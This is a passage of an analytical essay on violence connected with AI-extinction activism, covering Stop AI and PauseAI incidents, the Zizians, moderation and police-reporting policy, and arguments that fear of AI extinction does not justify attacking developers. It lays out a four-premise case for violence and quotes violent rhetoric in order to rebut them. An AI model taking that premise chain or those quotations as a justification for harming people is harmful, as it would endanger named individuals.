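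Reichstadter's case shows that such confusion can last for years if a founder leaves a group but continues the same protests in the same places. Stop AI said in April 2026 that it had removed him the year before. Morgan, in *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), wrote that he had left in August 2025 amid internal disputes. The accounts differ over whose decision it was but agree that he no longer belongs to the group. His 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic began on 1 September, after he had left by Morgan's account, yet Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* listed it in November among Stop AI's activities. In December 2025 he went to jail, accused of breaching a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. He has kept some ties to Stop AI. In February 2026 he was awaiting trial with one of its members over their protests at OpenAI, and he was recruiting people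 independently.

Since the November arrests, attention has moved to another hunger strike, by Elliot Callender, 22, outside Anthropic. He was on his tenth day when Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, asked whether the movement was ready for drastic measures. According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), Callender had listed eight conditions, including a public warning that AI might kill everyone, and said he would stop if any one were met. A hunger strike endangers only the striker, and PauseAI's protest code has no rule about it.

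Mission Local summed up Pho's report as describing a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates feel and their openness to drastic measures. Critics might attribute the gap to insincerity, but it is also what one would expect if the rules were working. On 19 November, over a hundred people who feared for humanity's future gathered at the offices of a company they blamed, and the most serious act the reports describe is the blocking of a door. Even the drastic measures in Pho's headline, hunger strikes and human barricades, are nonviolent.

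### The Kirchner case

Stop AI's rule failed, at least for a time, with one of the group's two founders, Sam Kirchner, then 27. He had often declared his commitment to nonviolence, and his friends believed him. They also found him hot-headed and saw that he was under strain. He often talked about the possibility that AI would kill his sister. "I could tell he was really depressed," Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the group's organisers, told Morgan. She had wanted to help, but he was "always very guarded".

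On 28 October 2025, Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who thought the group's message frightened people into doing nothing. At a planning meeting on 16 November, Kirchner quarrelled with the others over the wording for a demonstration and walked out. That evening, Hall says, Kirchner demanded access to the group's money and, when Hall refused, punched him several times in the head. Hall went to hospital, where staff examined him for concussion. By his account, Kirchner apologised the next morning but said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner has not given his own account, because he disappeared within days and reporters could not reach him.

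Members called the San Francisco police that Monday, but nothing came of the call. The group kept Kirchner away from its funds, expelled him and stayed in touch with him until the evening of Thursday 20 November. It wrote afterwards that it had not believed he was armed or an immediate threat. He then missed a court hearing about his arrest for blocking OpenAI's doors. Shortly before four o'clock on Friday morning, he posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Later that morning, members found his home unlocked and empty. His bicycle was gone, but he had left his laptop and phone. They called the police again and began alerting the major AI companies.

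The warning about Kirchner became more alarming as people relayed it. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, and that the colleague Kirchner had allegedly attacked was afraid he might get a weapon. Just before 11 a.m., someone told an emergency operator that a man was making threats near OpenAI's offices, and on a police radio recording an officer or dispatcher said he might already have bought weapons. OpenAI's communications staff wrote to employees that he had "expressed interest in causing physical harm" to them. The company kept people indoors and told them to take off their badges when they left, although a senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of an active threat. A week later, Transformer went further than Stop AI had, reporting that the colleague had stopped Kirchner from trying to buy weapons.

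Some callers may have known things that Stop AI left out. It is at least as likely that a frightened man's guess was being repeated as fact by the fourth telling. Either way, OpenAI was right to be careful. A group that calls the police can limit this distortion by writing down beforehand what its members saw, what the person said word for word, and what members only feared, and by giving everyone the same text.

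Stop AI made its public statement that day, partly to reach any other potential targets. PauseAI US then issued one too. Morgan found no trace of Kirchner in February 2026, and Goldman described him as still missing in mid-April. Neither connects him with any attack.

The warning signs are easier to see in hindsight. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* describes earlier statements in which Kirchner treated almost anything he did as justifiable because OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth". Stop AI could have challenged these remarks when he made them. But he was a founder, and the group's own proposal told members to do everything possible short of violence, so his colleagues may have heard only a stronger version of what they all believed.

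Stop AI has since tried to look after its members better. Its mentors from Extinction Rebellion teach "regenerative culture", in which activists build healthy relationships and care for one another. The group ended 2025 with a vigil at San Francisco City Hall instead of a protest at a company, and a speaker there prayed for the protection of every human life, including those of people who work at AI firms. It is impossible to know whether this approach would have helped Kirchner, but it gives members a chance to notice when one of them is in trouble.

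### What forum moderators saw before April 2026

Moderators had much less evidence to act on with Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of attacking Altman's home. He posted 34 messages in two years on PauseAI's Discord server, and moderators warned him about only one of them. His call in December 2025 "to actually act" could equally have come from someone organising a petition. Based on what is publicly known, a warning was proportionate.

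At Stop AI, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was told firmly that it would, and went quiet. The answer upheld the rule but left his reason for asking unknown. He might have wanted to argue against violence, learn how strict the forum was, or find people who shared an idea he already had. A moderator who had privately replied "yes, and why do you ask?" might have found out. Volunteers who run a busy forum cannot do that with every newcomer, but one who opens with a question about violence is surely unusual enough to merit five minutes.

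Neither exchange would have justified a call to the police. Together they look somewhat more worrying, but no account of the case describes the two groups sharing information, and PauseAI US had avoided working with Stop AI since its founding. Groups could agree to tell each other about people who raise the subject of violence. That would create a shared list of suspects, most of whom had done nothing, and anyone who fell out with one group might be excluded from all of them.

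After the attack, a PauseAI moderator began deleting Moreno-Gama's messages, but colleagues intervened. Prosecutors who must prove an intent to kill will want to know what he wrote in the weeks before, and to whom. His defence lawyer, who says that he had been advocating peaceful measures, needs the same record. PauseAI needs it too, because without the originals nobody could check its assurance that none of the 34 messages contained an explicit call to violence. US law also makes it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation. A routine clean-up without that intent is not the same offence, but a group might still have to explain why it deleted the messages.

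Under PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol*, Discord moderators must pass concerns to a designated safeguarding contact. That person judges the risk, decides whether to tell the police and keeps a confidential record of the events and the reasons for each decision. Moderators must also promptly remove content that poses a safeguarding risk. The protocol has no step for saving a copy first, so a moderator could follow it exactly and still lose the original post.

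PauseAI wrote the protocol mainly to protect its own participants, especially minors. Its list of warning signs describes a person in danger, with signs such as distress, fear, sudden changes in behaviour or being harassed. Kirchner would have matched this description, but a calm newcomer planning to hurt someone outside the group would not. The protocol does allow PauseAI to share information without consent when the wider community is at risk. A short second list would help members recognise someone planning violence, covering talk of a named target, interest in weapons, praise for past attackers and statements that peaceful methods have failed.

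### The Zizians

The worst violence by people from circles close to AI safety came from the Zizians, a group that rationalist organisations had shut out years before. The rationalist community, centred on the San Francisco Bay Area, studies how to reason better, and many of its members work on the dangers of AI. The Zizians are named after Ziz LaSota, a blogger who came to the area hoping to work on those dangers and attended workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation with close links to MIRI.

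LaSota and a small circle of followers developed their own beliefs, which Evan Ratliff described in WIRED in 2025. They held that killing animals for food was an atrocity on the scale of mass murder, and that the two halves of a person's brain could hold separate selves, one good and one evil. They took from decision theory, the study of rational choice, the idea that one should always resist threats, whatever the consequences, so that nobody has a reason to make them. They feared advanced AI but had also come to believe that MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality were corrupt. In November 2019, police arrested four of them in robes and masks after they blocked the way into a retreat for the centre's alumni.

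Six people died between 2022 and 2025: a California landlord who had a rent dispute with members of the group, the parents of one associate in Pennsylvania, a Border Patrol agent in Vermont, and two of the group's associates, who died in the confrontations with the landlord and the agent. Prosecutors have charged several people over the deaths in California and Vermont. These charges do not establish guilt, and a trial may not support the investigators' view that the group acted as a single body.

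It is doubtful whether any of this counts as violence in the name of AI safety. The members met through a community preoccupied with AI, and talk about the fate of the universe may have helped convince them that ordinary rules did not apply. But none of the dead worked on AI, and the known quarrels were about rent, family and the police. The group's public protest was against AI safety organisations, which it regarded as enemies. The killings are better evidence of what can happen inside a small, closed group with an extreme moral code than of what people do when they fear extinction.

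Rationalist organisations responded mainly by exclusion. The Center for Applied Rationality and others barred LaSota and close associates from events, and people in the community posted warnings on forums. An anonymous writer published a website describing the group's beliefs and methods so that newcomers would recognise the group if it approached them. These warnings probably made it harder for the group to recruit, and protected the people who ran events. But they did not reach the group's landlord, who had never heard of rationalism. By then the members were living together in trucks on his land and had few friends outside the group to argue with them.

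### How often other people know beforehand

Researchers on violence use the term "leakage" for signs of intent that an attacker lets others see before acting. *Bombing Alone*, by Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert, published in the Journal of Forensic Sciences in 2014, is the standard study of leakage among people who attack alone. It uses public sources, such as news reports and court records, to study 119 people in the United States and Europe who had carried out or planned terrorist acts, mostly alone, and who had been convicted or had died in the attempt.

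In 82% of the cases, other people knew about the grievance behind the plot. In 79%, others knew that the person was committed to an extremist ideology. In 64%, the person had told family or friends that he intended to take part in terrorism. The attacks were rarely sudden, and the attackers had often had dealings with a wider movement. The study supports the idea that people around an attacker can sometimes stop him. It is weaker evidence that forum moderators can, because family and friends knew the most, and PauseAI's volunteers were neither to Moreno-Gama, despite his 34 messages.

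Gill and his colleagues found no common profile, and they studied only people who had gone on to plan or commit an attack. Their figures therefore measure how often attackers showed warning signs beforehand. A moderator needs to know how often a person who sounds alarming turns out to be an attacker, and the figures can't be used to work that out.

Suppose a forum has 10,000 members, one of whom is planning an attack. There is a 64% chance that he writes something alarming, and 1% of the harmless members, about 100 people, also do so out of anger, despair or bad humour. Only about one in 160 of the members who write something alarming would then be the attacker. Now suppose that moderators count only much stronger signs, such as a named target together with an interest in weapons, which 30% of attackers but only one in 10,000 harmless members would show. Nearly one in four of the people they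 picked out would be dangerous, but they would miss the attacker 70% of the time. All these figures except the 64% are invented, but with attackers this rare, any realistic figures would leave moderators choosing between reporting many harmless people and missing most of the dangerous ones.

### Expelling people and reporting them

Expulsion cuts off a dangerous member's access to the group's money, events and good name. It also shows everyone else that the group enforces its rule, and it protects other members, which was reason enough after the alleged assault on Hall. But it also separates him from the people best placed to notice a change in him and talk him out of violence. Kirchner went from PauseAI, a large organisation with strict rules, to Stop AI, a small one with looser rules, and then to no organisation at all, with fewer people around him at each step who could have told him he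 was wrong.

Groups also exclude people for what they say, with similar results. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired the podcaster John Sherman to run its public engagement. It parted ways with him soon afterwards, when it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the danger from AI. Nobody has accused Sherman of planning violence, but an organisation that speaks to governments could hardly have kept him as its public voice. By November he had started his own organisation to warn the public about extinction, and his former employer had no say over what he said there.

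These cases don't show whether expulsion makes violence more likely. Kirchner is not reported to have attacked any company after Stop AI expelled him. People died after the rationalists shut out the Zizians, but years later and over other quarrels. PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama only after the attack, so his case is no evidence either way. The cases do suggest that a group should treat membership and contact as separate matters. Stop AI stayed in contact with Kirchner after expelling him, and it raised the alarm after he missed a court hearing and members went to his home to look for him. A group that bans someone from a forum could likewise ask one steady person, preferably someone the banned person likes, to keep in touch.

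PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* lists responses ranging from an informal reminder, through a formal warning, a behavioural agreement and a temporary suspension, to permanent exclusion and referral to the authorities. The group can also restrict a person's access while it investigates a complaint, without deciding that he is at fault. The steps short of a ban suit a frightened or angry member who has said something ugly and may not mean it, but they are a poor response to an assault, because the victim should not have to share a meeting with his attacker while the group tries to reform him.

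Reporting someone to the police can also do harm. A visit from armed officers is dangerous for somebody in a mental health crisis, and an immigrant may lose his visa or an employee his job. If members learn that a despairing remark may lead to a police visit, they will stop making such remarks where others can hear, and the people who most need a friend's attention will become harder to find. Reporting may have done harm in Kirchner's case. His name and alleged intentions were widely publicised within a day, and if he never meant to hurt anyone at OpenAI, the warnings may be part of the reason he has stayed away. Stop AI could not have known that, and it was right to call the police given an alleged assault, a renunciation of nonviolence, a demand for money and an empty home.

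It is sensible to set a low threshold for telling someone inside the group and a much higher one for telling the police. PauseAI's protocol comes close to this. Participants can raise a concern without being certain of harm, and PauseAI does not punish mistaken reports made in good faith. The designated safeguarding contact may go to the authorities if there is a risk of serious harm. That leaves much to the judgement of one person, who may have to decide at night, about a friend, with nobody to consult. PauseAI promises an outside contact for complaints about its own leaders but lists the name as "to be confirmed". A threat-assessment professional whom the safeguarding contact could phone before deciding would be at least as useful.

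## Whether belief in AI extinction would justify violence

PauseAI and Stop AI forbid their members to use violence, and many critics think the rule contradicts the belief behind it. If AI is going to kill everyone, they ask, how could it be wrong to stop it by force? They seldom set out the reasoning in full, but it needs four premises:

1. AI will probably kill everyone.
2. Certain people are causing this.
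3. Harming those people would prevent it.
4. Preventing it outweighs the harm.

Someone who accepted all four would have a reason to attack AI developers, or at least to approve of such attacks. Hardly anyone presents this argument as their own view. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo?* had "only ever heard people say that someone else's views imply this argument". If the document that police say they found on Moreno-Gama is genuine, its writer is an exception.

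### Dangerous or insincere

Some critics use the argument to call believers dangerous. According to The Verge, Krishnan, the White House adviser, wrote that the attack on Altman's home was "the logical outcome" of the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Others take the campaigners' restraint as proof of insincerity. In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz collected, one critic told a campaigner that "no one believes you actually think this", arguing that anyone who did would consider assassination justified.

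Both accusations overlook the argument's other premises. A person who rejects violence may still expect extinction, because he may think that attacks would fail or that killing is wrong whatever it achieves. A person who expects extinction is committed to violence only if he also accepts the other premises. Altman has voiced the same fear since at least 2015, as Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalls, and nobody infers that he must favour attacks on AI companies. A participant in the LessWrong discussion made the same point about ethical vegans, who believe that farms do terrible wrong to animals. The participant argued that people could just as well call violence against farmers the logical conclusion of the vegans' worldview.

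A few critics treat the use of the extinction warning to justify violence as a reason to think the warning false, or at least that it should not be voiced. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky ridicules this as the idea that no proposition can be true if somebody might use it to argue for violence. He is plainly right, because whether people can control a machine much smarter than themselves depends on the machine and their engineering, not on whether anyone has committed violence over the question.

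### Why an attack would not prevent extinction

Yudkowsky thinks AI will probably kill everyone if companies keep developing it, and he criticises the people running them, but he denies that harming them would prevent it. If Demis Hassabis decided tomorrow that the work was too dangerous and tried to shut Google DeepMind down, Yudkowsky writes, Google would fire and replace him. If Google's founders closed all its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one firm, its rivals would buy the chips it had meant to buy, because Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, cannot meet demand. No single researcher is essential either. If one never made the next advance, someone else would make a different one a few months later.

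An attack in San Francisco would not prevent someone in Iceland from building a superintelligence that could kill people everywhere. A ban therefore has to apply worldwide to protect anyone. Yudkowsky made this point to the sponsors of a proposed American ban on new data centres, who later added a provision against exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

He then contrasts AI with causes in which partial success counts. Stopping one coal-fired power station keeps some carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere, even if campaigners never stop another. Shutting down 5% of AI research, he argues, would not reduce the deaths by 5%, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

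Invented figures can illustrate the length of the delay. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away at the present pace. If the speed of research were proportional to the number of researchers, permanently losing 5% of them would delay it by about six months. But Yudkowsky says the delay would be less than 5%, because researchers get in each other's way and repeat each other's work, and some steps have to wait for others to finish. If speed rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, the delay would be about three months. If other companies also replaced the missing people within a year, it would be about nine days. The number of deaths would be the same in each case, some eight billion. An attack on one person would remove far less than 5% of the world's AI research.

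Soares attacks the same premise when he says that high stakes do not turn bad strategies into good ones. The greater the danger, the more valuable it is to reduce it, but an act that does not reduce the danger saves no one, even if eight billion lives are at stake. Yudkowsky's own illustration, that killing puppies does not cure a child's cancer, works less well. As a commenter under his essay pointed out, a man who attacks an AI executive thinks his act is related to the problem. He thinks his target is part of the cause, and he may be right. The commenter suggested a closer parallel, a father who kills cigarette smokers to keep his daughter's cancer from returning. Smoking does cause cancer, but killing smokers would not make her well.

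Yudkowsky finds a better comparison in the history of nuclear weapons. In 1945, many people expected that if every country acquired them, somebody would eventually use them. They did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove how frightened they were, because such attacks would not have changed any government's reasons for building bombs. Over the following decades, governments built an international system that slowed the spread of the weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on much of it despite their hostility.

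*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* goes beyond the argument from replaceability and claims that attacks would make extinction more likely. It predicts that frightened executives would speed up development, that laboratories would cite security to cancel outside audits, and that colleagues would treat employees who raised concerns as possible threats. It also predicts that China would refuse to deal with any movement linked to violence, which would matter greatly if the only remedy is an agreement that includes China. Even a rise in the chance of extinction from 98% to 99% would halve the chance of survival.

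These predictions have no data behind them, and they all support the same conclusion. A commenter complained that supporters of terrorism were unlikely to come forward to correct any mistakes. The essay's author agreed, and admitted leaving out the best case for the other side for fear of being quoted out of context. The loss of outside audits and trust seems fairly likely, since companies under threat do restrict outside access. It is harder to say whether fear would make executives hurry.

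### Whether delay would be worth having

Yudkowsky concedes that fewer researchers would mean slightly more time. His critics on LessWrong argued that this time might be worth a lot if governments used it to pass a law or scientists used it to solve the problem. One commenter thought that closing Google's laboratory could gain months if Google were in the lead. Another doubted that the best researchers are easy to replace, because Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had spent heavily on catching up and, in the commenter's view, failed.

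The objection holds if "It would not work" means that no attack could ever delay anything by a day. The defensible claim is that an attack would lose more time, or more chance of an agreement, than it gained. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the world has a 20% chance of agreeing on a ban before it is too late, and that every extra year would add two percentage points. The nine days gained in the earlier example would add about 0.05 points. If the attack lowered the chance by only half a point, because politicians no longer wanted to meet the campaigners, the loss would be ten times the gain. Someone could choose figures that gave the opposite result, but they would have to assume that an attack does almost no political damage, and the research on violent protest gives little support for that.

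Several companies are close enough to compete for first place, so the field does not depend on any one of them. This weakens the point about irreplaceable researchers, although talent may well decide which company is ahead if money could not buy Musk and Zuckerberg the lead. The commenter who thought of Google's laboratory was defending local laws and campaigns, which can build support for a wider agreement. As someone replied, political violence makes it harder to form coalitions behind such an agreement.

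A commenter on nablatheta's *Terrorism is bad actually*, a short Substack essay, raised a bleaker version. If international cooperation is hopeless and the end is near, might violence still "buy a month or two of normalcy for your loved ones"? The commenter saw honour in refusing and was not recommending violence. On these assumptions, however, the attacker no longer saves anybody. He kills or maims other people so that his own family can have a few more weeks, and his only evidence that they will get even that is his own forecast. Very few people would accept this justification in any other setting, such as a famine or a plague.

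Condemning violence only as futile still has the weakness critics saw in it, because the facts could change. A single company could, for example, be years ahead of all others and depend on one person's unwritten knowledge. Another of nablatheta's readers called the claim that terrorism fails one of the worst arguments on the planet, since people call terrorists liberators when they win. Yudkowsky himself mostly limits his claim about the success of nonviolent movements to countries with functioning police. Anyone who wants a reason against violence that would survive such changes has to dispute the premise that preventing extinction outweighs the harm.

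### The conditions for defending others by force

Most people think it is permissible to use force, even deadly force, to stop a murderer. The argument that AI extinction risk justifies violence is appealing because it resembles that case. But moral philosophers and criminal courts usually attach conditions to defending others, and four of them are relevant here.

**Necessity** requires that the defender have no less harmful way of averting the threat. An attack that would not avert the threat cannot be necessary, so all of Yudkowsky's points about replaceability apply here. The defender must also use peaceful means where they exist, and people who fear AI can vote, sue, demonstrate, publish and lobby. The sponsors of the American data-centre bill changed its text after hearing from Yudkowsky, although people who fear AI may still think these methods too slow.

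**Imminence** requires that the threat be under way or about to begin. This rule keeps people from killing because of a prediction while it could still prove wrong or someone else could still step in. The date of any extinction by AI is unknown, and whether it happens depends on many further decisions by engineers, investors and governments. A defender of violence might answer that the last chance to prevent a disaster can come long before the disaster, as when a ship's passengers have to stop a drunken captain before he leaves port. That is a fair objection to a strict rule of imminence, but the defender would still have to show that the violence was necessary. This would require knowing that it was the last chance and that this particular act would prevent the disaster, which nobody can know when several companies in several countries are developing AI.

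**Liability.** The person harmed must have lost his normal right not to be attacked, usually because he is responsible for the threat. The argument from extinction does somewhat better on this condition. An executive who says that his product might kill everyone, and builds it anyway, bears some responsibility if it does. He cannot fully excuse himself by saying that others would build it if he didn't. *What Deontological Bars?*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, mentions a poll asking whether people would become concentration camp guards if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as their colleagues. The camp would have its guards either way, yet most of us would think badly of someone who took the job. The fact that others would take his place therefore does little to excuse a developer, though it is a strong reason to think that attacking him would achieve nothing.

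This kind of responsibility falls far short of making someone liable to be killed. The executive intends no harm, may sincerely believe that a more careless rival would otherwise develop the technology first, and contributes a small part of a risk whose size experts dispute. The people around him, such as a relative or a night guard, have done even less, and nobody could seriously hold them liable for human extinction.

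**Proportion** requires that the harm an act inflicts not be excessive compared with the harm that the act itself would avert. A man who shoots a pickpocket, for example, cannot justify it by citing every theft in the city. Almost any injury is small beside eight billion deaths, but this supports the critics' argument only to the extent that the violent act would avert those deaths.

A tiny chance of preventing extinction doesn't justify killing, because nobody can estimate such chances well enough to know whether an attack would save more lives than it took. If an attack had one chance in a million of preventing extinction, that alone would save eight thousand lives on average, more than the attack would take. But the same attack could just as easily have two chances in a million of causing extinction, by wrecking an agreement or handing AI development to less careful people.

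### Why the rule should hold for people who are sure

Given what anyone knows about AI, the attack on Altman's home would fail these tests, but necessity and proportion both depend partly on whether violence would work. Alexander gives two reasons why nobody should assassinate an elected leader whose policies will kill thousands, and the second depends less on this. The first is that the assassin is probably wrong about the consequences. The second, which applies even if he is right, is that far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than really are, and the two groups feel equally sure of themselves. A rule that let the real ones kill would in practice let all of them kill, so the only stable rule is one that everybody obeys, including those who happen to be right.

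nablatheta makes a similar case from the social contract. Many people throughout history have believed that they were saving their country or the world, and some of them were correct. If all of them had used violence and nobody had restrained them, everyone would have been worse off. People now settle enormous disputes in courts and elections, where somebody with no strength at all can beat a government, and that depends on each side's giving up the option of force even when it is certain of its cause.

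For example, the argument from extinction can be turned against the people who make it. Some people expect advanced AI to cure ageing. A commenter under a copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, Yudkowsky's 2023 article for TIME, wrote that such people would see a 30-year ban as "mass manslaughter, maybe mass murder", and put the toll at 1.9 to 3.8 billion people. With "AI campaigners" in place of "AI developers", the four premises would justify attacking Yudkowsky. Mowshowitz reports that some supporters of faster AI have called for violence against its opponents on these grounds. If each side may attack when it is sure enough, both will, and the better armed side will win, whether or not it is right about AI.

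Alexander is less certain when the rule stops applying. He suggests that people should not be the first to break a norm that generally works, but worries that someone eager to break it will always find a sign that it has already failed. For example, he does not think the attempts on President Trump's life justify retaliation, but he expects some paranoid person to think they do.

Some philosophers hold that moral rules give way when the stakes are catastrophic enough, and human extinction is the obvious example. Even on their view, an act is exempt from the rule only if it would avert the catastrophe. Someone who relies on that exception has to show that his attack would prevent extinction, so the replaceability reply applies again. The two replies are stronger together. The moral rule still applies to someone who has convinced himself that violence would work, and if he thinks the stakes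 have cancelled the rule, the facts about AI research are still a reason against violence.

Yudkowsky evidently opposes violence on both practical and moral grounds. When people asked on Twitter whether he would approve of terrorism if it were practical, he said no and linked to an older essay of his arguing that ends do not justify means among humans. The commenter who reported this still wanted somebody to explain why ordinary goodness should hold in extreme situations, and suggested that it should because people most need to be able to trust one another when the world may be ending.

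### Lawful and unlawful force

Yudkowsky does accept some uses of force. He wants an international treaty that would gather the specialised chips used for AI into a limited number of supervised data centres, and he says that states would have to enforce it. He begins his essay with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue is the result of holding a gun to somebody's head. He once took this to mean that government is simply violence, but he now thinks there is an important difference between force that people can predict and avoid and force that they cannot.

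Yudkowsky argues that most people feel less threatened by someone who calls for a law than by someone who calls for street violence, because they can avoid punishment by obeying the law. A taxpayer knows that if he pays, he will be left alone. The rules may be unjust, as in Yudkowsky's example of a peasant who must hand over two-thirds of his harvest, but even the peasant can learn them and stay out of prison. Someone who lives among people ready to attack whoever they judge to be a danger has no such protection, because he can't know who they are or what will provoke them. Yudkowsky wants Altman to be subject to laws but safe from street violence.

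The distinction also answers the charge that anyone who believes AI threatens extinction must support any force that might help. A ban has to apply reliably everywhere. Governments acting together could at least attempt that, while an individual with a weapon could not. Someone who fears extinction therefore has a reason to want the treaty that does not extend to the attack.

Some readers objected that states do not always deserve this trust. One cited the English Civil War, arguing that Parliament's use of force against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament upheld norms the king was breaking, not because it was part of the state. A reader in Russia had found the whole distinction unintuitive because, the reader wrote, Russian laws are so broad that everyone breaks them. The authorities can then punish whomever they like, so nobody can avoid this kind of force even though it is lawful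 on paper.

These examples weaken the simple view that state violence is lawful and private violence is unlawful. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this by describing a high-functioning state and adding that not all countries are like that. His test is whether people can know the rules and keep out of trouble, which a government can fail and a lone attacker always fails. Parliament was an assembly that could claim to speak for others, and it defended rules that both sides had professed to accept. A man who decides by himself that an executive must die has no such claim and is defending no such rules. The Russian reader added that before the war in Ukraine, even dissidents with far better grounds for violence had mostly argued against it, because the regime was better at it and ordinary people would not support them.

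Another reader asked what should happen if lawmakers refuse to act because technology companies have bought too much influence. That may well happen, but losing a political fight, even an unfair one, is different from living where political opposition is forbidden. Most people with a cause believe at some point that they have lost because of their opponents' money, so if that were enough to justify violence, it would justify a great deal of violence.

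### The dispute over the TIME article

The distinction between lawful and unlawful force is hardest to draw between countries. As nablatheta notes, no world government holds a monopoly on force, so every treaty ultimately depends on what its signatories are prepared to do. Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* appeared in TIME on 29 March 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, with limits on computing power and no exceptions for militaries. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster of AI chips, he wrote, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

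Critics have cited the sentence ever since as a call for violence, often paraphrasing it as "bombing datacenters", words Yudkowsky did not use. He says that he had one day to write the article and thought his wording was careful, because "rogue" and "airstrike" imply governments enforcing a ban, not somebody with a truck bomb. He spelled out the threat because he thinks vague threats are dangerous, arguing that wars have started when one government failed to understand what another would fight over.

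He also objects to the claim that he proposed "nuking" data centres, and says that a conventional missile would do. But a commenter under his 2026 essay found a podcast from early 2023 in which he wondered how the world might reach a treaty under which America and China would use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster. He later withdrew the remark. In the TIME article, he wrote that allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange", and placed preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear war. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, therefore describes his priorities bluntly but recognisably, though he was not proposing to start such a war.

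Days after the attack on Altman's home, Liron Shapira debated Yudkowsky's article on his online show with John Alioto, an AI engineer, in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (2026). Shapira, who puts the chance of catastrophe at around 50%, said the proposal could play out in many ways, including one in which somebody breaks the treaty, ignores every warning and suffers an airstrike. He agreed that the strike would be violence, but thought it misleading to describe the whole proposal by that outcome, since enforcing any law can end in violence. Alioto held only the attacker responsible for the attack, but objected that the article made no exceptions for allies or for people who work in data centres. He asked whether Yudkowsky would bomb a data centre under the Kremlin if Russia had never agreed to the treaty.

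Alioto urged campaigners to follow Carl Sagan, the astronomer who argued publicly for nuclear disarmament, rather than the Weathermen, who bombed the US Capitol. Yudkowsky could accept that advice without changing his policy, because he is asking for a treaty, and the number of nuclear warheads fell partly because governments signed treaties.

The question about Russia is harder for him. On the Effective Altruism Forum, readers argued in 2023 over whether the proposal was a treaty at all. Some said it only asked governments to treat AI as they would a country building biological weapons, trying diplomacy and sanctions before any bombing. Others replied that nobody enforces a treaty by attacking countries that never signed it. Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 came up as a precedent, but a commenter under another copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to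 Shut It All Down* answered that the raid had been unlawful and that no treaty had authorised it, though the commenter still thought Israel had been right to carry it out.

The critics have the stronger argument here. Under the United Nations Charter, a state may use force in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and a private agreement among some countries to bomb others meets neither condition. The airstrikes Yudkowsky advocates might be predictable and avoidable, which is what he values in law, but they would probably be unlawful without the Security Council's approval. That counts against his policy, but it doesn't make the policy a call for private violence. *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, an essay on how people interpret controversial claims, observes that advocating violence by individuals is taboo, while advocating widely supported force between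 states is not.

Support for the airstrikes also depends heavily on how likely someone thinks extinction is. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the plan made sense for someone who put the danger above 99%, which the reader took to be Yudkowsky's view, but "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20%. The case against attacking an executive doesn't depend on that estimate. If the danger is small, there is little to prevent, and if it is nearly certain, his competitors will carry on without him.

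## Whether warnings of extinction move people to violence

A belief can move people to violence without justifying it. Some listeners may be convinced by an argument for attacking AI developers even if it is a bad one, and others may act out of fear without considering any argument. Determining whether extinction warnings led a particular attacker to violence would require working out what he would have done if nobody had told him that AI might kill everyone.

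### How a warning could be connected with an attack

The simplest possibility is that the warnings persuade people that violence is necessary. A person with no interest in violence hears that AI will probably kill his family, believes it, and concludes that somebody has to stop AI by force.

People who warn of extinction often also say who is to blame, which can turn general dread into anger at particular people. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 20% chance of extinction gives listeners no one to target, but they could find a target in a statement by Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter. According to Techdirt, he wrote in September 2024 that if people treated AI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head".

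A warning can also produce despair. Someone who thinks everyone will be dead in a few years may stop caring about prison, his career or his own life, and may lose patience with petitions that could take a decade to work.

A person's motive for violence may also come before any concern about extinction. Someone who already wants to hurt somebody, or to be a hero, may look for a cause large enough to excuse violence, such as saving the human race. In other cases, the person has a grievance or an illness unrelated to AI and only expresses it in terms of extinction, as he might have written about nuclear war or the devil forty years ago.

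These routes call for different remedies. If warnings persuade people to attack, the warning itself does the harm. If the accusations are the problem, campaigners could drop them and keep the warning. If a man was already violent, softer language might change only what he wrote in his manifesto or whom he attacked. An AI executive would still have reason to object to talk that makes him a target, even if the total amount of violence stays the same.

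| Route | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | No interest in violence before he met the warnings; writings that reason from extinction to attack | Threats or violence that came earlier |
| Blame | A target whom campaigners had singled out, described in their terms | A target nobody had named, or one chosen for another reason |
| Despair | Lawful efforts, then remarks that they had failed or that time had run out | Continued campaigning and plans for the future |
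| Attraction | Earlier enthusiasm for violence; moves from cause to cause | Long commitment to this cause before any talk of violence |
| Vocabulary | Illness or a personal crisis first, with the talk of AI arriving late | The same beliefs and intentions while well and settled |

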